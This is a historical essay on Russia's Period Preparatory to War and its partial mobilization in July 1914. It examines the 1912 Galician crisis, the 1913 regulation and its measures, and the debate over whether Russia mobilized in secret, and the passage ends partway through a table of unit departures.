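# Russia's Period Preparatory to War and partial mobilization as ambiguous signals in 1914

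## The July crisis and what mobilization meant in 1914

The Period Preparatory to War was a legal state of heightened military readiness in the Russian Empire, one stage short of mobilization. The Russian government issued the rules for it in 1913 and put it into force on 26 July 1914, during a diplomatic crisis over Serbia. Within four days Russia had also ordered a partial mobilization, meant for use against Austria-Hungary alone, and then a general mobilization of its whole army. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Historians still disagree about whether the Period Preparatory to War was mobilization under another name or the precaution of a government that saw a war starting nearby. Its measures were an ambiguous signal, meaning observable acts compatible with both a defensive and an aggressive intention.

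### The ultimatum and the alliances

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Ministers in Vienna blamed Serbia, whose nationalists wanted the empire's South Slav lands, and most of them wanted war with Serbia. On 5 July Berlin promised them unconditional support, the so-called blank cheque. Annika Mombauer, in 1914-1918-Online's *July Crisis 1914*, describes how they then drew up demands that they expected Serbia to refuse. Russia regarded itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples, and the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister told his colleagues on 7 July that a war with Serbia could become a war with Russia.

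The Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade delivered the ultimatum at 6 p.m. on 23 July. Vienna had held it back until the French president was leaving St Petersburg, so that French and Russian leaders could not work out a reply face to face. Most of the ten demands concerned propaganda, arms smuggling and the dismissal of officials. Points five and six went further, obliging Serbia to let Austro-Hungarian officials help suppress subversion on Serbian soil and take part in the inquiry into the murder (*The Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia*, Project Rastko's English text). Serbia had forty-eight hours to reply. It accepted almost everything, but the minister broke off relations anyway. His instructions were that, however the Serbs reacted, he was to leave and "it must come to war".

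Two alliances connected this quarrel to the rest of Europe. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, though Italy stayed neutral in 1914. Russia and France had signed a military convention in 1892. According to Sergeev's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014), if the Triple Alliance countries began to mobilize, Russia and France would at once begin concentrating their own forces, Russia with at least 700,000 to 800,000 men and France with 1,300,000. The convention therefore made mobilization by one side a reason for military action by the other, before any fighting began. Britain had an understanding with Russia and France but no treaty that obliged it to fight.

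### The people and the two calendars

In Russia the decision to mobilize lay with the emperor, Nicholas II. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, thought war was "unavoidable" as soon as he saw the ultimatum, but then became more hopeful for a few days. Vladimir Sukhomlinov was war minister. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the General Staff only since the spring, relied for technical advice on General Sergei Dobrorolsky, the head of the staff's mobilization section.

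Much of what historians know about the Russian orders comes from Dobrorolsky's memoir. He wrote it in exile after the civil war, and within two years it had appeared in German and French, where writers used it in the argument over war guilt. Konstantin Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация* ("Mobilization as Provocation"), gives reasons to read it with care. Dobrorolsky presented himself as the one soldier who had known from the start that Russia could not avoid fighting Germany, and claims of such foresight are common in memoirs. His most quoted line also changed in translation. In French, German and English it says that the war was already decided after the first Russian decisions, which suggests that someone in St Petersburg had decided it. The original Russian is impersonal and fatalistic, and Tarasov thinks it could even mean that Germany had settled the question. The memoir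 is probably a better guide to which orders went out and when than to what anyone intended.

In Germany, Wilhelm II was emperor and supreme commander, and Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg headed the civilian government. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, chief of the General Staff, had been saying "the sooner, the better" about a European war since at least December 1912. Count Friedrich von Pourtalès, the German ambassador in St Petersburg, carried most of the warnings and assurances between the two capitals.

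Russia and Serbia still used the Julian calendar, which ran thirteen days behind the Western one, so 24 July in Berlin was 11 July in St Petersburg. Documents of the time often give both dates. The ultimatum required a declaration in the Serbian official gazette of "July 26/13", and a telegram from Yanushkevich to Warsaw named 17/30 July as the first day of general mobilization. A reader who mistook a Julian date for a Western one would date a Russian order almost two weeks too early. The dates used here are New Style (Western).

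### From the call-up notice to the frontier

A European army in peacetime had officers, barracks, guns and two or three years' worth of young conscripts, but its regiments were well below war strength. Mobilization brought them up to that level by calling up reservists and gathering horses and supplies. The next stage, concentration, moved the mobilized units, mostly by rail, to their starting positions near the frontier.

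The mobilization order went by telegraph from the capital to the military districts, the territorial commands that ran mobilization in each region, and local officials posted it or took it from door to door. A reservist left his farm or factory and reported to a depot, where he received a uniform and a rifle and joined his unit, while officers requisitioned horses and carts. When the unit was complete, it boarded a train, got off some way short of the border, and marched to its place in the line. HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe* notes that French recruits typically needed two train journeys, one to the depot and one to the front, which delayed France by two or three days relative to Germany. Russian depots were up to 200 miles behind the front.

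Routine matters could delay even the first stage of mobilization. When Franz Joseph, the Austro-Hungarian emperor, ordered mobilization of the corps meant for Serbia, the alert was delayed until Monday 27 July because regional post offices were partly unstaffed on a Sunday, according to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*.

Concentrating an army at the frontier depended on railways. The model was Prussia in 1870, which, according to HistoryNet, moved nearly half a million men with their horses and guns to the frontier in eleven days along nine lines. Officials had to follow complicated timetables and curtail civilian traffic. By 1914 the armies were several times larger. Rauchensteiner puts Russian capacity at 260 trains a day to the deployment zones, over five double-track and four single-track lines.

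Concentration is a more immediate threat to a neighbour than mobilization alone. An army that has mobilized without concentrating is large but scattered among its garrison towns, so the neighbour still has some time to respond. It has much less once trains are carrying the troops to the border. Other countries can find it hard to tell which stage an army has reached, because both involve moving soldiers, horses and wagons, and much of the preparation for either looks like ordinary army business.

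How long it all took was the number every general staff wanted. Sergeev gives the Russian General Staff's own calculations, including its estimates for its likely enemies:

| Force | Days until ready |
|---|---|
| Russia, estimate of 1911 | 16–18 |
| Russia, estimate of 1913 | 13–15 |
| Germany, against Russia | 12 |
| Austria-Hungary | 16 |
| Russian troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan | about 40 |

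On these figures, Russia cut its lag behind Germany from 4–6 days to 1–3 days in two years, and drew slightly ahead of Austria-Hungary. In the early 1890s the French staff had assumed that Russia was slower than both, as Luntinen (1984), in *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914*, shows from the French military archives. The Russian army would be "ready" before it was complete. As the last row shows, its most distant troops would still be on their way weeks after the first battles.

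### Why Germany needed a slow Russia

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and did not think it could win on both fronts at once, so it planned to defeat them in turn. In *The Schlieffen Plan (1905)*, a memorandum of December 1905, Schlieffen, then chief of the General Staff, proposed sending nearly the whole army west, through Belgium and the Netherlands and around the French border fortresses. According to Oliver Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), in 1914-1918-Online, the Germans were to destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilizing, then move their troops by train to fight Russia. Until then, a small force would have to hold the east.

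Germany's plan to defeat France in about forty days before turning east depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. In 1905 that was a fair assumption. Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, and Schlieffen could write that France "cannot count on effective support from Russia". In 1906 German intelligence still estimated that Russian mobilization would take thirty days, which would leave Germany's eastern provinces exposed for about ten. Using the Russian staff's estimate for 1913, the exposure grows to twenty-five days or more. This comparison is crude because the figures come from two different staffs, but it shows why the change alarmed Berlin. A few days' difference in the speed of Russian mobilization could determine whether the plan was feasible.

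Russian planners assumed that the bulk of the German army would be in France, and they meant to take advantage of its absence. Mobilization Schedule 19A, the plan in force in 1914, therefore sent most of the Russian armies against Austria-Hungary and two against Germany. Yuri Danilov, the staff's quartermaster-general, had counted on a sixty-day window to attack East Prussia.

From about 1910 German intelligence could tell that Russian mobilization was getting faster. This left Germany fewer days to respond, so it had reason to move at the first sign of Russian mobilization, whatever the year. The General Staff also calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong for Germany to have any prospect of winning. That was an argument for a different kind of war, a preventive one fought before the balance got worse.

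Moltke had meanwhile made the plan more rigid. He decided not to invade the Netherlands, so that Germany could keep trading through Dutch ports during a blockade. The invading armies therefore had to pass through a narrower stretch of Belgium, where the fortress of Liège stood in the way. Moltke planned to seize it in a surprise attack at the start of the war. In 1913 he also dropped the General Staff's alternative plan for a main deployment in the east. After that, Stein points out, Germany had no way of fighting Russia without attacking France first. On 1 August 1914, when a misunderstanding suggested that Britain might stay neutral, leaders in Berlin tried to send the army east only, but they no longer had a plan for doing so.

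For Germany, mobilization led directly to attack. The timetable did not let the army reach war strength and then wait while diplomats talked, because each day of waiting reduced Germany's lead over Russia and gave the Belgians longer to prepare Liège. Germany mobilized on 1 August, and its troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August and Belgium on 4 August.

Russia's position was different because none of its plans depended on taking a foreign fortress in the first days, it had enough territory to assemble armies well behind the border, and a delay would not ruin the whole plan. Its armies could therefore, in principle, mobilize and then stay in place for weeks. Russian leaders relied on this during the crisis when they insisted that their early measures did not make war unavoidable.

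A Russian staff officer might have cautioned against reading too much into the phrase "in principle", and the record partly supports that view.

Although the remark is invented, real evidence supports it. When the French and Russian chiefs of staff discussed their convention in 1891, they agreed to answer aggression by the Triple Alliance with immediate mobilization and to start the war on the first day of mobilization. Luntinen adds that the Russian chief planned to send cavalry across the frontier to disrupt the enemy's concentration. Two decades later, Schedule 19A called for Russian armies to take the offensive before general mobilization was complete. Russia could wait, but its promises to France and its own war plan both gave it reasons not to.

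Frantz, in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*, argued that the Russian General Staff must have understood that Germany could answer a Russian general mobilization only by opening hostilities at once, because waiting would forfeit its military advantage. Frantz was an archivist at the German Reichsarchiv, writing soon after the war with an obvious interest in shifting blame, but the military logic holds up. That logic does not imply that the timetables took the decision out of everyone's hands, the view that A. J. P. Taylor called "war by timetable". In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military pressures overwhelmed the political process, partly because the danger of war itself pushed governments to bargain.

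### From 23 July to 1 August

The hours given for the Russian orders come from Dobrorolsky's account, as Frantz summarizes it.

- 23 July: Austria-Hungary delivers its ultimatum to Serbia at 6 p.m.
- 24 July: The Russian Council of Ministers agrees to seek permission for a mobilization, should events require one.
- 25 July: Serbia accepts nearly all the demands, and Austria-Hungary breaks off relations.
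- 26 July: Russia begins the Period Preparatory to War in the early hours.
- 27 July: The alert for mobilization against Serbia goes out in Austria-Hungary.
- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia.
- 29 July: Nicholas II withdraws an order for general mobilization at about 9.30 p.m., and the order for partial mobilization goes out around midnight.
- 30 July: The order for Russian general mobilization goes out shortly after 6 p.m.
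- 31 July: Germany proclaims a state of imminent danger of war and demands that Russia halt its mobilization.
- 1 August: Germany orders general mobilization and declares war on Russia.

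## The 1912 crisis and the rules for the Period Preparatory to War

In October 1912 Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro went to war with the Ottoman Empire and within weeks took most of its territory in Europe. Austria-Hungary, which did not want a larger Serbia on its border, quietly began to strengthen its army there and in Galicia, its province next to Russia. For about four months the Russian government had to judge what these secret preparations meant and how far to answer them. Germany faced much the same problem with Russia's preparations in July 1914.

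### Secret reinforcements in Galicia

Russia knew a good deal about these preparations because it had a spy in Austria-Hungary, known in St Petersburg as Agent No. 25. Menning (2019), in *The Legacy of Agent No. 25*, thinks he was probably Colonel Alfred Redl, a former head of Austro-Hungarian counterintelligence, though the evidence does not prove it. The agent had already supplied photographs of whole deployment plans. In November and December 1912 he sent at least five messages about current troop movements.

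According to his messages and those of other agents, the three corps based in Galicia were secretly mobilizing. (A corps had more than 30,000 men.) Corps deeper inside the empire were sending them separate infantry battalions and cavalry squadrons without the usual supply services, which brought the three corps to the strength of five. Daily freight trains carried provisions to Galicia, and the Vienna arsenal was sending guns to the fortresses there. Menning estimates the total reinforcement at 75,000 to 85,000 men.

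That was a small number by the standards of 1914, and it alarmed the Russians mainly because of where the men were. In 1910 Russia had moved five and a half corps from its western frontier into the interior. Only two corps, both below strength, now covered the railway from Lublin through Kholm to Kovel, north of the Galician border. Under the recently adopted Mobilization Schedule 19A, two armies were to assemble along that railway, with many of their troops coming from the distant Moscow and Kazan districts.

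An army that assembles by rail arrives in stages over a couple of weeks, so if the Austro-Hungarians crossed the border early, they could seize the corridor before most of the Russian trains reached it. Mobilizing in reply would not help Russia, because Austria-Hungary's further reinforcements could reach Galicia one to two weeks sooner than Russia's could reach the railway. General Nikolai Kliuev, chief of staff of the Warsaw military district, concluded that the two armies could not count on assembling in the corridor while the Austrian army stood on the frontier, and would have to form farther back, behind the Western Bug river and the fortress of Brest-Litovsk.

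By retreating, Russia would have given up ten Polish provinces at the outset, and any Russian force that advanced into East Prussia would have risked an attack from behind. Russia could therefore not have supported France by attacking Germany on the sixteenth day of mobilization.

In the first half of November, Nicholas II made his initial response by keeping the senior class of conscripts in service after they had finished their term. This required no call-up notices or troop trains, and it gave each of the four corps facing Galicia about 10,000 extra men, roughly 40,000 in all, or about half of what Austria-Hungary had added.

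### Sukhomlinov's proposal and Kokovtsov's objection

Sukhomlinov, the war minister, wanted to go further and proposed a limited mobilization. The telegrams ordering it were ready by 22 November, but before anyone sent them, Nicholas decided to consult his senior ministers. Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister, objected that the measures could well lead to war, and he thought Russia was unprepared for it. Nicholas reluctantly gave way and cancelled the order.

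The most quoted part of this story comes from Kokovtsov's memoirs, which appeared in English in 1935. In them Sukhomlinov answers that war will come whatever Russia does, and that Russia would do well to "begin it as soon as possible". He adds that he and Nicholas have faith in the army. At the Council of Ministers the next day, Sukhomlinov praised the army's splendid condition, and most ministers seemed to agree. Nicholas dismissed Kokovtsov early in 1914.

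Historians disagree about how far to believe Kokovtsov's account. He wrote it after a lost war and a revolution, and as the man who had advised caution, he had a motive to sharpen the contrast. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Marc Trachtenberg notes that Dominic Lieven would not accept the account uncritically, though Lieven does not accuse Kokovtsov of misrepresenting Sukhomlinov. Trachtenberg himself doubts that Sukhomlinov was sincere. In July 1914 Sukhomlinov took a hard line in official meetings while making sure, through informal channels, that the foreign minister knew how weak Russia was. Trachtenberg thinks Christopher Clark was probably mistaken to take the 1912 remarks at face value in *The Sleepwalkers*. He finds it more revealing that a war minister felt obliged to talk this way when much of the Russian press and propertied class wanted firm support for the Slavs.

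The military facts supported Kokovtsov's position. If Menning's comparison of distances is right, mobilizing in November 1912 would have started a mobilization race that Russia was badly placed to win. The army also had no workable plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone, and it still had none in July 1914.

### Waiting it out

Nicholas had some reason to think waiting was safe. On 17 November Agent No. 25 wrote that people in Vienna talked of nothing but war. He added that nobody could get a decision out of the Foreign Ministry, and that the chief of the general staff was passive and had no influence. The Russian military attaché in Vienna independently formed the same impression of divided leaders. A later message gave 15 December as the date preparations would be complete and added the single word "Ultimatum". When that day passed without incident, the Russians concluded that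 war was not imminent.

On 24 December Nicholas moved some cavalry closer to the frontier and kept the senior class in service past the New Year. If Austria-Hungary attacked, he would pull his armies back into the interior. The tension lasted until the beginning of March 1913. Menning gives the spy some of the credit for the peaceful outcome, along with the prospect of a diplomatic settlement in London. That seems fair, but the tsar could also risk being wrong because his armies had room to retreat. A government whose war plan depended on acting first would have found it much harder to hold back on the strength of the same reports.

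After the crisis, Russian General Staff officers reviewed their intelligence and drew up what amounted to a short list of warning signs. They now assumed that the three Galician corps would mobilize secretly at the start of any future crisis, or even before it. In 1911 they had estimated that Austria-Hungary would need three corps for a war limited to Serbia. By March 1914 the estimate was six, and material from Agent No. 25 put the maximum at seven. Any larger number would suggest that Vienna was preparing for more than a war with Serbia. These assumptions made the General Staff quicker to notice a real threat in Galicia, but they also meant that in the next crisis Russian officers would count the three Galician corps as mobilizing before they had seen them do so.

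### Drafting the regulation

According to Sergeev, a commission drawn from several ministries had a draft of the rules for the Period Preparatory to War ready in May 1912, five months before the Balkan war began. Its chairman was General Aleksandr Lukomskii, then head of the General Staff's mobilization section, the post that Dobrorolsky held in 1914. Menning describes the measure as a direct consequence of the 1912 crisis, but the commission cannot have got the idea from the crisis. The crisis could easily have persuaded the government to adopt it, however, because Russia had just spent a winter choosing between keeping some conscripts in barracks and ordering a mobilization that might start a war, with very few options in between.

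Nicholas approved the regulation on 2 March 1913 in the Western calendar. Sergeev gives "2 (15) March", which would make the Western date 15 March. But an unsigned Russian account, *Предмобилизационное планирование в Российской империи* ("Pre-mobilization Planning in the Russian Empire"), dates the approval to 17 February in the Russian calendar, which is 2 March in the Western one. The most likely explanation for the later date is that someone mistook 2 March for a Russian date and converted it again.

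In Sergeev's account, the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that the Period Preparatory to War had begun. An emergency meeting of the whole cabinet then examined their decision, and the emperor gave final approval. Russia had never before had a set procedure for making this decision. The new procedure involved civilians earlier than in November 1912, when the mobilization telegrams were written before the emperor called in his senior ministers.

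Sergeev also writes that the three ministers first had to agree that war was *inevitable*. If the regulation did require this, the Russian government formally declared that it had given up on peace when it started the Period Preparatory to War on 26 July 1914, five days before Germany proclaimed its own state of imminent danger of war.

The evidence for it is thin. The Russian version of Sergeev's article uses the same word, *неизбежность*, so this is not a translation error. But both versions cite the archival draft of May 1912 for the passage, and Nicholas signed the final text ten months later, after a serious crisis. Even the draft's preamble refers only to a more or less prolonged period of diplomatic complications, which it says always precedes the opening of hostilities. The unsigned account defines the period in the approved regulation in nearly the same terms. It says that the supreme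 authority decided when the period began and mentions no finding that war was inevitable.

The structure of the regulation also counts against Sergeev's reading. It had one set of measures for the start of the period and another for use if diplomatic relations got worse. Ministers who already considered war inevitable would have had little reason to wait and see whether relations got worse. The approved regulation probably required them to judge only that a crisis was dangerous. Anyone who wants to use the stronger version as evidence about 1914 would need to find it in the final text. Menning notes that the text is reprinted in the Soviet document series *Mezhdunarodnye otnosheniia v epokhu imperializma*, series 3, volume V.

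The preamble may well be right that diplomatic complications precede every war, but many such complications, including those of the winter just past, do not lead to one. Nobody can know during a crisis whether it is "preparatory to war", yet that was the legal name for the precautions. A foreign government that heard the name could reasonably take it as a statement of intent.

### Four frontiers and 95 million rubles

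The regulation covered the whole empire. Sergeev lists four regions where political tension might lead to armed conflict, with estimates of what the measures would cost five ministries (War, Navy, Interior, Communications and Finance):

| Region | Estimated cost, million rubles |
|---|---|
| Western border | about 50 |
| Far East | over 20 |
| Turkestan | about 13 |
| Caucasus | almost 12 |
| Total | about 95 |

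These figures come from the same archival file as the draft, so they may not match what the government finally approved. Still, nearly half the money was for frontiers in Asia and the Caucasus, which suggests the commission was writing rules for emergencies in general rather than for a single war.

In Sergeev's summary, the western border is a single region facing both Germany and Austria-Hungary, and there is no provision for a crisis with only one of them. If the final regulation had the same gap, Russian officials who applied it in the west would have been taking precautions against Germany even when their dispute was only with Austria-Hungary.

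### The two lists of measures

The unsigned account sets out ten measures for the start of the period and six more, of what it calls a more open character, for use if relations deteriorated. The regulation did not group them by purpose. Sorted that way, they look like this:

| Purpose | From the start | If relations worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting territory, railways and stores | Guarding the frontier strip; moving cavalry and forward infantry to covering positions; placing fortress garrisons according to their combat tasks; readying property for evacuation | Posting guards on railways; sending parties to destroy chosen stretches of track; laying mines at coastal fortresses and carrying out the most important works at inland ones; test-firing guns and finding their range |
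| Speeding a later mobilization | Running the War Ministry's factories at full capacity; preparing railways for troop trains; raising stocks to wartime levels; making up ammunition for local artillery depots; preparing units to mobilize; returning troops from camps to their permanent quarters | Moving wartime supplies to the fortresses and to the areas where the armies would concentrate |
| Keeping or adding men | Suspending the transfer of commanders to the reserve | Calling up reservists and militiamen for training |

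Most of these are measures any army would take if it thought its neighbours might soon be fighting. Some fit badly with a plan to attack. An army that means to advance along a railway has little use for a party waiting to destroy the line, although a careful general might want one in case the advance failed.

The measures that speed mobilization are harder to interpret. A regiment that is back in its barracks, with full stores and its paperwork in order, will be ready sooner once the order comes, whoever starts the war. These steps pose no immediate threat, but they shorten Russia's mobilization, and the German war plan depended on that mobilization being slow. A German staff officer could therefore object to the measures without believing that Russia wanted war.

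One item in the opening set required the cavalry and infantry that covered the frontier to move to their positions *under the guise of manoeuvres*. Their task was defensive, to shield the mobilization and concentration of the main army. But the Russian staff had also considered using cavalry for early raids across the border, and Russian cavalry stood close to war strength even in peacetime. An observer across the frontier would have trouble telling a cavalry division on a screening mission from one about to raid. If he also found out that the manoeuvres were a pretence, he would have less reason to believe the next innocent explanation.

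In the unsigned account, the War Ministry's role was to coordinate the other departments. Neither that account nor Sergeev's names a measure that the ministry could order on its own. Some measures, such as raising output at its own factories, seem routine and probably didn't need anyone else's consent. But keeping conscripts past their term had required a decision by the emperor in 1912.

### What the regulation did not authorize

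The Period Preparatory to War stopped short of mobilization and concentration as the Russian army understood them. Menning notes that it did not provide for a mass call-up of reservists, the assembly of troops, or the movement of large formations to the frontier for deployment, so he rejects the description "secret mobilization". The measures he gives as examples of what it did include are modest, such as recalling officers from leave and guarding railway bridges. The unsigned account calls the period a special *hidden* stage of mobilization, but the measures it describes mostly fit Menning's view better than that label. None of its sixteen items covers requisitioning horses and carts, which a regiment needed before it could take the field.

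Menning's position has two weak points. He refers readers to a 1922 article by Dobrorolsky, who helped to carry out the mobilization of 1914 and was replying to a German interpretation of it, so he was hardly a neutral witness. Menning's argument also depends heavily on the word "mass", because the second set of measures allowed the army to call up reservists and militiamen for training. The unsigned account gives no upper limit on their number. A few thousand men reporting for exercises would be a precaution, but if the army had called up enough of them in the frontier districts, the regiments there would have approached war strength without anyone calling it mobilization. That is close to what Austria-Hungary had done in Galicia.

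As written, the regulation was a set of precautions with one large loophole. Whether Russia used that loophole depends on the orders its government issued in July 1914.

### The document on lulling the enemy

Writers who believe that Russia deceived Germany in 1914 often quote a Russian document from November 1912, the month of Sukhomlinov's proposal. It recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to "lull to sleep as much as possible the enemy's fears". The German army captured it with other Russian files during the war. Robert Hoeniger analysed the captured papers in a 1919 book, as did Frantz, the Reichsarchiv archivist, in a 1924 book. The American historian Sidney Fay then quoted the document in *The Origins of the World War*, which brought it to English readers.

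In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg argues that Russia kept its early measures secret because the further it could get before Germany reacted, the less chance Germany would have of defeating France first. He adds that the attempt at secrecy is evidence that Russian leaders knew the measures were risky, since they could have taken harmless steps openly.

The document shows that, twenty months before the war, Russian military planners saw negotiation as a way to gain time for their preparations. This makes it harder to treat Russian assurances in a later crisis as obviously sincere. The winter of 1912 helps explain the planners' thinking. They had just discovered that an enemy might reach Russian railway stations before their own armies did, so they would naturally look for ways to gain a week or two.

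The document cannot show what Sazonov, the foreign minister, was doing when he negotiated in July 1914. To connect it to those negotiations, a historian would need evidence that the Foreign Ministry had accepted its advice or that someone acted on it during the crisis. Hoeniger and Frantz also shared the German interest in shifting blame for the war. This gave them a strong incentive to pick out the most damaging lines, though it is no reason to think the document false.

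The order to disguise troop movements as manoeuvres is better evidence of planned concealment, because it belonged to the regulation in force in 1914. But it proves something narrower, that Russian officers were to hide what certain units near the border were doing. The regulation does not establish whether Russian diplomats were to hide what their government intended.

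## What Russia did between 24 and 29 July, and whether it was hidden mobilization

The Russian Council of Ministers met on 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum, and took five decisions, which are recorded in the official journal of the meeting (World War I Document Archive, *Russian Memorandum of Advice to Serbia*, 1914). Two were diplomatic. Sazonov would ask the other great powers to persuade Vienna to extend its deadline, so they had time to examine the evidence about the murder. He would also advise Serbia, if it could not defend itself alone, to let an invading army in without a fight and entrust its fate to the great powers.

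The decision on mobilization was conditional. It authorized the war and navy ministers to ask for the emperor's consent to mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan districts and the fleets, "according to the progress of events". Russia mobilized no forces on 24 July. The remaining two decisions took effect at once, allowing the war minister to start gathering stores of war material and the finance minister to reduce his ministry's funds in Germany and Austria.

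Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* puts Russia's deposits in Berlin at 100 million roubles and says the Russian embassy there was instructed to move them on 24 July, before the deadline for Serbia's reply to the ultimatum. The sum was slightly more than the estimated cost of the Period Preparatory to War on all four of Russia's frontiers. Moving the money brought no troops closer to the border, and any finance minister who thought war possible would have wanted his deposits out of reach. But it does show that the ministers already thought on 24 July that Germany might seize them.

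The ministers had proposed mobilizing only the Black Sea fleet, but Nicholas added "Baltic" to the journal by hand and changed "fleet" to "fleets". Austria-Hungary had no Baltic coast, so the addition makes sense mainly as a precaution against Germany. The plan to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone therefore included a step against Germany from its first day, although a defensive one. Sergeev explains that the Baltic fleet had almost no chance against the German navy and planned to protect the Gulf of Finland and the capital with minefields and submarines.

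On 25 July Nicholas presided over a council at Krasnoe Selo, the army's summer camp outside St Petersburg. Partial mobilization remained a decision in principle. According to a French diplomatic circular of 26 July, it would take effect only if Austria-Hungary began operations against Serbia, and after consultation with Sazonov. The Period Preparatory to War had no such condition and began in the early hours of 26 July.

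### The orders of 26 July

The best evidence of what began that day is an order that the German army captured during the war. In it, General Martos, who commanded XV Corps in Warsaw, told his 8th Infantry Division that the emperor had fixed 26 July as the start of the period "in the whole territory of European Russia". He told it to take every measure that the regulation's two lists assigned to troop commanders. The order appears in *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* (1919) ("Russia's Mobilization for the World War"), a book based on German General Staff files, which argues throughout that Russia mobilized in secret.

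The regulation reserved its second list for a worsening crisis, so the government had gone straight to the higher level of readiness. According to the German book, Russia began carrying out both lists in full. The papers attached to Martos's order suggest that the measures were more limited. From the first list, the division had to stop discharging men, recall everyone on leave by telegraph, and buy enough carts and baggage horses to meet peacetime standards. It also had to draw flour and fodder, reshoe its horses, fit their harness, and issue clothing and weapons.

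The division's only task from the second list in the papers was to fetch its war maps if a higher staff was storing them. The units had to return the maps if no mobilization order followed. The more serious items on that list, including extra call-ups of reservists, required an order from the War Ministry, so Martos could not have started them himself. The division received follow-up instructions to do everything calmly and "without superfluous announcements".

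The table sorts the measures by type and place. Captured Russian papers confirm the recall from camp, the state of war at Kovno and the arrival of the hussars at Mława. Most of the other entries depend on reports from German observers and are less certain.

| Type | Warsaw and Vilna districts, facing Germany | Elsewhere in European Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and troops | Return from summer camps to barracks; recall from leave | The same; early commissions for officer cadets in St Petersburg |
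| Frontier | Hussars and mounted sappers at Mława, infantry and a battery at Wirballen, 27 July | Units from Kiev, Odessa and Kishinev on their way to the Austrian frontier, by 29 July |
| Railways and bridges | Guards on lines near Warsaw and Kovno, demolition parties at Kalisz and Wirballen, 28 July | Two railway regiments on their way from Kiev to the Austrian frontier, by 29 July |
| Fortresses | State of war at Kovno, 26 July; Osowiec closed to outsiders, by 28 July | None reported |
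| Horses | Purchases for baggage trains; reports of levies in Warsaw, Kalisz and Płock provinces, by 29 July | Reports of extra horses for St Petersburg units |
| Reservists | Reports of call-ups to Osowiec, by 29 July | Reports of call-ups of reserve officers in Odessa and of men for a hussar regiment in Moscow, 27–28 July |
| Ports and fleet | Mines at Dünamünde, near Riga, by 28 July | Harbour lights out at Helsingfors, by 29 July |

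The border guards had orders to equip themselves for the field but to stay at their posts. On 27 and 28 July some of them withdrew inland anyway, which Russian plans reserved for mobilization itself. The German book later concluded that they had acted hastily and against instructions, and several posts were back in place by 29 July. Some other activity had nothing to do with a foreign war. The 1st Guards Cavalry Division, for example, returned to St Petersburg on 25 July to deal with worker unrest.

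### Why the measures covered the German frontier

The regulation did not oblige Russia to prepare on the German frontier. According to the captured extracts, the war and navy ministers could decide whether the civil authorities' first-list measures covered the whole empire or only part of it, depending on the likely enemy. The Council of Ministers had to name the regions for the second list. The government could therefore have confined much of the Period Preparatory to War to the districts facing Austria-Hungary, but it chose not to. Rauchensteiner says that the first steps covered the entire empire, but Martos's order limits them to European Russia.

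The Warsaw district's location partly explains that choice. The district bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary, and its southern edge contained the Lublin–Kholm–Kovel railway, which the Russian staff had feared losing in 1912. Leaving the district out would have exposed the railway again.

This argument does not cover Kovno, which belonged to the Vilna district and faced East Prussia, or the mines near Riga. In both places the government was taking precautions against Germany. It had some reason to, because according to Menning the Russian spy in Austria-Hungary had reported in 1912 that Germany was promising its ally six corps if that year's crisis led to war. Preparing only against Austria-Hungary would have meant assuming that Germany would stay out.

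Intelligence from Austria-Hungary made that bet look worse. On 27 July the Russian General Staff believed that six Austro-Hungarian corps and parts of two others were mobilizing. By the evening of 28 July, after Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia, its estimate had risen to thirteen corps, more than three-quarters of the Habsburg army. Even without the three corps in Galicia, that left ten, three more than the staff thought Austria-Hungary would need against Serbia.

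That evening Yanushkevich sent out a warning order naming 30 July as the first day of general mobilization. It called nobody up, and Nicholas had not yet approved any mobilization. But by then the General Staff was clearly preparing the districts for a war with Germany as well. Menning describes the order as a natural response to the intelligence, and it may have been, but it is also the fact hardest to reconcile with the view that the preparations were purely precautionary.

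### Whether it was secret mobilization

Sean McMeekin's *July 1914* describes the preparations as secret mobilization, a term Menning rejects. The dispute is partly about words, but the substantive question is how many men and horses Russia took in before the partial mobilization took effect on 30 July.

The closing chapter of *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* makes the most extreme claim, that the Period Preparatory to War put every active unit in European Russia on a war footing, short only of some men and part of the horses. The book relies heavily on the men Russia called in for exercises, which was the loophole in the regulation. It counts 890,000 of them in 1914, against 456,000 in 1911, and cites prisoners of war who said the army had kept men it had called up between April and June in service until the war began. From this it estimates that Russia had perhaps half a million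 more men available than its official peacetime strength.

That estimate is hard to accept as it stands. The 890,000 is the total number of men called up, and we cannot tell from it how many were in barracks on any given day. A prisoner could speak for himself and perhaps his company, but he could not know how many others the army had kept. These men had also joined their units between April and June, at least three weeks before the ultimatum, so they are evidence of a growing army and not of a secret response to the July crisis.

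The book offers stronger evidence in what the Russians called verification mobilizations. Under rules issued in 1911, the army could, as an exercise, call up all the reservists in one or more rural counties, take horses and carts from the population, and bring selected units to full war strength. Prisoners said the 221st Infantry Regiment went through this on 27 July. The 280th was complete on 28 July and travelled that day from Kiev to Kholm, on the vulnerable railway.

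If the prisoners were right, two regiments mobilized under another name, and one of them moved to a likely war zone. I think this is the best evidence for McMeekin's description, but it covers only two regiments.

The same book also prints evidence against a general call-up. Its compilers used prisoners' statements to count the units that left their garrisons for the frontier each day:

| Date | Units leaving for the frontier |
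|---|---|
| 26 July | 5 |
| 27 July | 5 |
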